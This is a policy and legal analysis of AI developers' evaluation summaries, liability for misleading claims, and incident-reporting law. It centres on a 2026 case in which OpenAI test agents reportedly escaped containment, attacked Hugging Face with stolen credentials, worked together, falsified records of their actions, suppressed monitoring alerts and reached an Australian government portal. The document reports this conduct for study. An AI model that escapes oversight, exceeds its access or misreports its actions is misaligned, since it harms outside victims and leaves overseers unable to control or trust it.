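Both sets of scores are genuine. The Standard harness lets readers compare models under equal conditions, and the Adapter gives a better idea of what a customer using OpenAI's features can achieve. ARC Prize published both and said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

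OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, states in its opening paragraph that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". It mentions the harness only in a footnote, which describes two changed settings but gives neither Astra's 62.7% score on the Standard harness nor the size of the difference. The results table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's 62.7% on that harness is still a huge improvement over Sol's score. OpenAI knew that the harness mattered, because five weeks earlier it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about the same effect on Sol.

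The 99.9% is also the highest score across six reasoning settings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. That matches ARC Prize's result at the maximum setting, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the score from a better-performing setting. OpenAI told Forlini that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal.

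Journalists who went to ARC Prize's page did better than those who relied on OpenAI's. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) put the standard score first, and the blogger Willison gave both scores. The news site TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* called the result "third-party verification of a genuine jump" and did not mention the harness. TNW later admitted, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without that caveat. The correction is to TNW's credit, but it can't reach everyone who saw the first version.

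Careful testers can also leave a condition out of a summary. ARC Prize states in its opening summary that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, but mentions only further down that this was with the Provider Adapter. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize makes the same claim in a quotation on OpenAI's launch page, where he refers to "our" human baseline. In the Japanese edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the translator turned "our" into "set by OpenAI", and "the best model we've ever tested" into the best that OpenAI had tested, so a Japanese reader would think that OpenAI had evaluated its own model.

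### Experiments on summaries

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014), by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, measured how much a slanted summary affects expert readers. The researchers took 30 abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Each abstract had "spin", meaning that it stressed something favourable, such as a secondary result. The researchers wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin, then randomly assigned each of 300 clinicians to read one version of one abstract.

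Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest and only just distinguishable from zero. These clinicians also rated the trial as less rigorous and were keener to read the full article. They seem to have thought better of the treatment despite being suspicious, so warning readers to be sceptical may not fully protect them.

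News reports often repeat exaggerations from the institution that did the research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Petroc Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the underlying studies and the news coverage. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but the coverage of Astra fits the pattern.

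In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models for conclusions broader than those in the original. A model might turn "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". Three of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of their summaries. The machine-written summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries by human experts. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Some of the models, including a Claude model, did much better than others. Developers have since replaced all ten, so these rates may not apply to current models.

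In a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters check about 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news, and 45% had at least one significant problem. System cards might be harder to summarise than news, because the meaning of a result often depends on phrases such as "on this harness". A buyer who asks a model to condense a card should at least check every number she plans to use against the original.

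### Who answers when a summary misleads

Suppose the drug company builds a research assistant on Pell's model because Pell published the sentence about substantial compliance. The assistant gets a dose wrong by a factor of ten and ruins experiments worth $3 million. The auditor's full report was accurate, and the drug company relied on the summary in good faith.

**Contract.** Business terms for AI services commonly disclaim promises about accuracy, cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees, and state that the written agreement replaces anything said earlier. If the company pays Pell $200,000 a year and the cap holds, the company bears at least $2.8 million of the loss. The published summary probably doesn't count as a promise unless the company had it written into the contract. A California statute makes liability disclaimers and caps void where Pell would use them to escape liability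 for deliberate fraud.

**Misrepresentation.** The company could argue that Pell's sentence was a half-truth, literally true but misleading because of what it omitted. To claim negligent misrepresentation, the company would generally have to show that Pell was careless, that it was justified in relying on the sentence and that doing so caused its loss. Pell would reply that the redacted report was on the same website and that an audit of catastrophic risk has nothing to do with doses. The company would probably lose. Its case would be stronger if Pell had written "the auditor found no exceptions" or had described the audit as a test of accuracy. The Illinois act doesn't help the company because, as Crowell & Moring note, it creates no private right to sue over these duties.

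**The auditor.** In *Ultramares v. Touche* (New York, 1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make careless accountants liable to everyone who might read their work. California's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). A client can sue an auditor for a negligent audit, but outsiders generally need to show fraud or that the auditor meant the report to influence them in particular. An auditor who has never heard of the drug company is therefore unlikely to owe it anything, even for a careless report. This rule keeps audits affordable, but it leaves most of those who rely on them without a claim.

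**Securities law.** Investors have more protection than customers. The main US anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that this ban doesn't cover pure silence. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the Court held that a company may be liable for a misleading opinion if it leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. It added that one junior lawyer's disagreement need not make an opinion misleading, so a developer would not have to report every internal doubt about a threshold.

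In *Janus* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement under Rule 10b-5 is whoever has final authority over it. OpenAI, rather than METR, would therefore be responsible for OpenAI's summary of METR's work. Someone who knowingly passes on another person's lie in order to deceive investors can also be liable, but a journalist who honestly repeats a mistake is not committing securities fraud.

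EU law has a rule for accurate documents with bad summaries. A company that offers securities to the public usually has to publish a prospectus with a short summary. Nobody is liable on the basis of the summary alone, or a translation of it, unless it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent when read with the rest of the prospectus, or fails to provide the key information investors need. This protects an honest author who had to leave out less important details. State laws on AI could apply the same rule to audit summaries.

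**Insurers.** The company might repeat Pell's sentence when it applies for insurance. In many US states, an insurer can cancel a policy from the start if the applicant gave it materially false information, sometimes even by mistake. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, alleging that the manufacturer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. The company should describe exactly what the auditor examined and attach the report, so that the insurer can make its own judgement.

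Relying on a supplier's summary in good faith gives a company little protection against claims by its own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement about fares and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability will apply to software, including AI. A person injured by a defective product will be able to claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and the manufacturer will not avoid liability by showing that it trusted a supplier's summary. The manufacturer may be able to recover the money from the supplier, depending on their contract.

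The party that relied on the summary therefore bears most of the loss, although the developer knew more. The buyer can best change this during procurement, when she can still choose another model. She can ask Pell to promise in the contract that its summary is consistent with the full report, to tell her when either changes, and to accept a higher cap on its liability if the promise is false. A small buyer may get none of these terms, but a hospital network or a government department might get them, and smaller buyers could then ask for the same wording.

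### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating summarises in a single grade how likely investors are to get their money back. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) study a borrower or a bond and publish the grade, with AAA the highest. Since the 1970s the seller of the bond has usually paid for the rating.

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold bonds backed by the pool. The senior bonds, which had the first claim on the money, could be much safer than the average loan, but only if borrowers did not all default together. Suppose ten loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior bond loses money only if at least four default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1.3%. If all ten loans default together or not at all, it is 10%. An investor who saw only "AAA" could not tell which assumption the rating agency had made.

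Regulators relied on the grades too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using them in its capital rules for brokers in 1975. Under a 2001 rule, an American bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of mortgage bonds rated AAA or AA, but $8 if the rating was BBB. A high grade was therefore worth money to the bank even if nobody there believed it. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC power to supervise the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings.

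The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Because so many institutions had relied on the same few rating agencies, they were all wrong at the same time.

For years the agencies argued that ratings were opinions protected by the right to free speech. S&P paid $1.375 billion in a 2015 settlement with the US government and several states. An Australian court had gone further in 2012, ruling that S&P owed a duty of care to local councils that had lost most of their money on complex notes it had rated AAA. The judge found that no reasonable agency would have given that grade. She divided the damages equally among S&P, the bank that created the notes and the firm that sold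 them, so the seller could not escape liability by citing the rating. An appeal court largely upheld the decision in 2014.

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and made it easier for investors to sue a rating agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate. Under SEC rules that followed, a rating agency must publish a form with each rating that gives its main assumptions, its limits and uncertainty, how it would change if an assumption failed, and any conflicts of interest. A responsible person must attest that the seller's wishes did not influence the rating. The EU made rating agencies liable to investors for certain serious breaches committed deliberately or through gross negligence. It also required a separate symbol for complex products, so that their AAA would not look like a government's.

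One of the American changes largely failed. Dodd-Frank removed an exemption that had protected rating agencies from liability for ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies then refused to let sellers quote their ratings. Some of these documents had to include ratings, so sales were at risk of stopping. The day after the president signed the act, SEC staff allowed sellers to leave the ratings out, and later extended this permission indefinitely. As a result, the new liability applied to few ratings, and investors could still find the ratings elsewhere.

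Regulators continued to rely on ratings in some cases. When the Federal Reserve supported lending in 2020, one of its programmes accepted only securities with top ratings from at least two agencies. It needed to act fast, and a common grade saves thousands of institutions from repeating the same analysis. AI buyers have good reason to want a grade too. But if insurers and government departments begin to require "AAL-2", a moderate assurance level for an audit, developers will look for the auditor who grants it most easily. If legislators make auditors liable for public summaries, they should also require every audit to include a signed summary. Otherwise, auditors may refuse to let developers quote them.

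### What a summary needs

A relying party can trace responsibility more easily if a summary has these features:

- **A named author and approver.** OpenAI labelled its account of METR's work as its own but did not mention its power to approve METR's post.
- **The auditor's signature on the summary itself.** The signature that Illinois requires is on the full report, so Pell could summarise it selectively.
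- **Conditions beside the number.** OpenAI put the harness for Astra's 99.9% in a footnote, and much of the press never mentioned it.
- **Comparisons on equal terms.** OpenAI set Astra's score on one harness against Sol's on another.
- **The range of results.** Sol's time horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, and a reader given only one of these would not know how much depended on the scoring.
- **The most important bad result or disagreement.** OpenAI left UK AISI's jailbreaks out of its six main points.
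- **The scope, with the main exclusions.** The drug company took an audit of catastrophic risk as reassurance about doses.
- **The main assumption, and what happens if it fails.** Investors in AAA mortgage bonds did not know how much depended on borrowers defaulting independently.
- **The intended readers and use.** Courts often ask whether the author meant the person who relied on a statement to do so.
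- **A date, a version and a list of changes.** Forlini found that OpenAI had changed five results on its launch page within hours, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told her that companies should report what changed in the test when they revise a score.
- **A link to the exact passage in the original, which prevails if the two differ.** A Japanese reader could then have discovered that the human baseline was ARC Prize's.

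A summary can cover several features in one sentence, so developers can't fairly object that including them all makes it too long. For Astra's result, OpenAI could have written: "ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At maximum reasoning it scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and 98.6% with OpenAI's own features. Its best score at any setting was 99.9%. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI."

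## Reporting incidents and enforcing false claims

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped one such test and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. The oversight may also have been weaker than this assurance suggests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that testing organisations such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test.

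When events contradict a safety claim, the developer may have to report what happened and may also be liable for the claim.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
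- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

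New York's list is nearly the same, but a developer there will have 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred. Illinois appears to have adopted the 72 hours too, though the exact deadline needs checking against the signed act. New York's period is much shorter than California's, but it can start later. A company that spends three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies could meet New York's deadline after missing California's.

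The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines them mainly by their results: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds deadlines, which run from the day a signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory has two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

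| | Incidents covered | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The four kinds above | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals, once a year from 2027 |
| New York, from 2027 | Practically the same | 72 hours | DIGIT | No right to the individual reports |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Practically the same | Apparently 72 hours | State authorities | No right to the individual reports |
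| EU Code | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |

California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. A buyer might learn from the annual totals that developers reported six incidents in a year, but not that four of them were Pell's. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require anyone to warn the company whose systems a model broke into.

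Victims can file reports themselves, because the state's reporting form must be open to the public. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### Was the Hugging Face attack an incident?

Only the Californian and European rules were in force in July 2026. Three of SB 53's four incident definitions almost certainly do not cover the attack. The ones about stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody is known to have died or been hurt. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack is not known to have caused harm on that scale. Damage to intangible property counts towards the law's $1 billion threshold, but a fall in a company's share value does not.

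The fourth definition, on deception, is harder to judge. METR found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the exercise was designed to bring out hacking skill rather than deceit towards OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue that agents trying to learn how an exercise was scored did not show a materially greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar losses. The state could reply that SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and that these agents carried out such an attack and hid part of it.

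If the state is right, the next dispute would be over when OpenAI discovered the deception. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, which would put the deadline at 4 August. But METR did not learn about the falsified records until its third visit, and if OpenAI learned of them no earlier, it could say that it discovered the deception then. The rule gives developers with poor monitoring more time to report, because they discover incidents later. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because the report would be confidential.

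The EU Code fits the event better, because it names cyberattacks and applies even if no one was hurt. OpenAI would have had until about 25 July to report it to the AI Office. The company might object that the Act covers models on the EU market, but nearly all the agents ran on an internal research model.

Official accounts have blurred the distinction between releasing a model and testing it internally. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) more accurately describes the event as a test of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. The difference matters legally because an internal test, unlike a release, does not trigger a transparency report.

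Lesser events are even less likely to qualify. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a November lawsuit against five developers, lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote counts. None of these, as described, killed or injured anyone, so a developer could treat all three as outside the state definitions. Yet each would interest a buyer who had read that the developer keeps its agents contained. Legislators could close most of this gap by adding to those definitions any unauthorised access by a model to a real outside system, whatever the harm. That would produce many minor reports, but regulators would learn how often containment fails.

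### Who disclosed what, and when

The Hugging Face attack became public in stages:

- **11–13 July 2026.** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face discloses that someone has broken into its systems.
- **20 July.** OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and begins to contain them.
- **21 July.** OpenAI announces an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.
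- **August.** A coalition of 15 states demands more information from OpenAI.
- **26 August.** OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports. METR's report adds that the agents worked together and that some falsified records.
- **16 September.** OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing such incidents. It promises to lean towards transparency even when it is unsure how significant an event is, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.
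- **16 November.** The state reveals that OpenAI has told it of more than 80 losses of control during testing.

The victim therefore disclosed the incident first. OpenAI disclosed it within a day of identifying its agents, which is fast, but the public waited another five weeks for an independent account of the agents' deception.

The second case concerns the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme:

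- **June 2026.** An OpenAI agent gains access to the portal. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites that month.
- **August.** OpenAI becomes aware of the access.
- **10 September.** OpenAI tells the Australian government.
- **23 September.** The BBC and *The New York Times* report it.

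OpenAI told the government between ten and 40 days after learning of the incident, depending on when in August it found out. Ten days would be tolerable for a company still working out what its agent had done, but 40 would be hard to defend, because the portal's operator might still have had a security hole to fix. If the Code applied, OpenAI owed the AI Office in Brussels a report by 5 September at the latest, five days before it told the affected country's government.

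On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic published several cases together instead of waiting for each to be exposed, but the oldest was more than three months old by then. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Reuters notes that developers have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

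### Employees as a second channel

Some facts will reach the state only if an employee reports them. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

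SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A risk analyst at Pell would qualify, but a product engineer who noticed that an agent had switched off its monitor probably would not. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of law. SB 53 gives neither of them special protection for talking to a journalist.

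If Pell dismisses the analyst, she only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. Pell must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her even without the report. She can ask a court for a quick temporary order, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, Pell may also have to pay her legal fees.

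Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and brief its officers and directors every quarter on reports and responses, excluding any director accused in a report. Directors would then find it hard to claim later that they did not know about the problem.

Illinois has its own whistleblower provisions, while employees in New York depend mainly on the state's general labour law. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool.

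An employee can report things that fall outside the incident definitions. Suppose Pell publishes that it monitors every test, but the analyst knows that it left one running unwatched for a weekend. If nothing went wrong, there was no incident, but the published statement may still have violated the act, so she can report the possible violation.

### Bans on false statements

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have similar bans.

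California exempts a statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone does not excuse a careless claim. If Mythos 5.1 turned out to cross the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic could point to its expert grades and its stated uncertainty, and would probably be exempt. A developer that sincerely wrote "does not cross" after one afternoon of testing would not be. The ban also does not cover claims on other subjects, such as the accuracy of a model's dose calculations.

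The exemption covers only statements. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, with no exception for good faith. A company that honestly misreads its framework can therefore be liable for violating it, although the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation was.

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although the reporting duty and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk apply to every frontier developer. A company with revenue of $400 million that lied about its model's weapons risk would break the act but not face the act's fine.

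| | Who can bring a case | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general only | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | Appears to match New York's |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

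The EU fine covers breaches of the Act and incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission. The Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks, so regulators would use consumer law against such claims.

Even the largest state fine, $3 million, is tiny for a leading developer. It is 0.015% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, roughly the annualised figure OpenAI reported for 2025. The EU maximum for that company would be $600 million, or 200 times as much. A state could seek several fines for several violations, but courts have not yet decided how to count violations. Publishing one false sentence that a million people then read might count as one violation.

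### The first SB 53 complaint

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that it had released the model without them.

OpenAI disputed the interpretation of its framework. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone over long periods. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law.

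The Midas Project could not take this to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can, and no court has found a breach. The dispute is still a useful test of the act, because a company's duty to follow its framework is weak if the company may decide after the release what an unclear promise meant. A court could discourage this by reading unclear wording as an ordinary reader would have understood it on the day of the release.

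### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. Reuters reported that this was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations.

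The suit rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, and neither the Associated Press nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* mentions a claim under it. A breach of SB 53 could still enter the case as an "unlawful" practice, because the act preserves remedies under other laws.

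Bonta had practical reasons to choose the older laws. He wants a court order changing how OpenAI runs its tests, along with any profits the court finds that the company made from the misconduct. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty and does not mention an order of that kind. Under the older laws, he also does not have to prove that the attack fits one of SB 53's four definitions of an incident.

He seeks fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But California courts have counted large numbers of violations in consumer cases. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If a court counted OpenAI's safety assurances in a similar way, the total could far exceed any fine available under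 SB 53.

The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. California courts held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and three companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, a California judge rejected a nuisance case against opioid makers. OpenAI may argue that the attack did not harm most Californians, while the state relies heavily on the danger of future attacks.

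The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The Los Angeles Times dates the investigative subpoena to September, and International Business Times UK dates it to October.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. The problem may be common to the technology, but that does not rebut the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. The published reports are a better response to the charge of secrecy, though they do not cover all 80 or more cases.

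Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* repeated the phrase. International Business Times UK explains that OpenAI itself reported these cases as losses of control, and that they are not all confirmed cyberattacks.

### Other routes to enforcement

Private groups can also use the Unfair Competition Law. In their November suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other non-profits ask for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They can't collect civil penalties, and they have to show that they lost money or property. A non-profit can sometimes do this by proving that it diverted staff and funds to respond to the practice it is challenging. In 2013 California's Supreme Court let private plaintiffs base such a suit on a federal statute they could not have enforced directly,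 so the non-profits might be able to rely on SB 53 in the same way. But a court could decide that the legislature meant to leave enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general.

At the federal level, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The inquiry does not in itself amount to an accusation. The FTC could argue that breaking a public pledge is a deceptive practice. It would have to show that the company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices.

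The FTC has long used this theory against companies that broke their privacy promises. It fits a company that says "outside experts test every model before release" while skipping the tests better than one that openly withdraws a pledge, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its framework in February. The first company is misdescribing what it does now, while the second has given consumers a chance to notice the change. It may be harder to show that the pledge mattered to consumers, since someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails may never have heard of it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, as it did with Facebook, which paid $5 billion in 2019.

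In the EU, the Commission can formally request documents and information from a developer and set a deadline. It does not have to find a breach first, so a request is only weak evidence of one. A developer such as OpenAI would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover if it answered incompletely, for example by sending only blog posts. California's attorney general, by contrast, has to ask a court to enforce his subpoenas.

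### Does liability discourage disclosure?

Developers have some reason to think that candour hurts them, because the state and the non-profits use developers' own statements in their complaints. A cautious lawyer who read these complaints would advise the next developer to publish less. The state's complaint includes the figure of 80 losses of control, which OpenAI gave it. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The non-profits quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

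The usual reply is that the law punishes false statements and not frank ones. OpenAI's report on the suppressed alerts hurts the company mainly because it had earlier promised robust monitoring. The state would have had a much weaker case against a developer that had described its monitoring as unreliable from the start.

This reply is sound for statements but incomplete for incidents, because a company can often say nothing at all. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost Pell $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and that outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering it if Pell stays silent. If they do, Pell pays the $5 million and a fine. With a fine of $1 million, silence costs Pell 0.5 × $6 million on average, or $3 million, so silence is cheaper. In general, if disclosure costs D and the chance of discovery is q, silence is the more expensive choice only when

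fine > D(1 − q) / q

In this hypothetical case, the fine would have to exceed $5 million, or $20 million if the chance of discovery were only 20%. Legislators can raise the fine or make discovery more likely by giving auditors access to logs and protecting employees who report incidents. They can also lower the cost of disclosure by reducing penalties for a company that reports promptly, without excusing whatever caused the incident.

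All of this works only where the law requires a report. If the Hugging Face attack was not a critical safety incident, SB 53 would not have penalised OpenAI for keeping quiet about it, and the fear of lawsuits would have given the company a reason to do so. Governor-elect Becerra's promise of "full incident reporting" will therefore depend more on how legislators define an incident than on the deadline they set for reporting one.

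## What disclosure has achieved in other fields

Governments in the United States made restaurants, mines, factories and hospitals publish safety information years before California passed SB 53, and economists have studied whether these organisations' conduct improved. Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among organisations a law covers with the change among similar organisations it doesn't cover. If accidents fall by 15% at covered mines and by 5% at other mines, the estimated effect of the law is a fall of ten percentage points. The estimate is only right if both groups would have changed at the same pace without the law, so critics usually attack the choice of comparison group.

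### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. From January 1998, Los Angeles County gave restaurants a hygiene grade card after each inspection, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display it. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but few customers knew the results.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, the year Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before their introduction, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Because inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also looked at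 hospital admissions for food-related illness, which fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that supporters of grading cited the hospital result in 61% of the debates it identified. Using many more years of data, the paper also found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the period that Jin and Leslie studied. Neighboring Orange County introduced no grades, yet its salmonella cases fell even faster than Los Angeles's in 1998.

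| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles began grading | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. They found nearly the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. They also found that the original model relied on the false assumption that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the comparison area. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the benefit disappeared.

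In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but said it remained significant compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Such spillovers can't explain the part of the decline that came before 1998, and Ho and colleagues had tested for them and found no significant ones.

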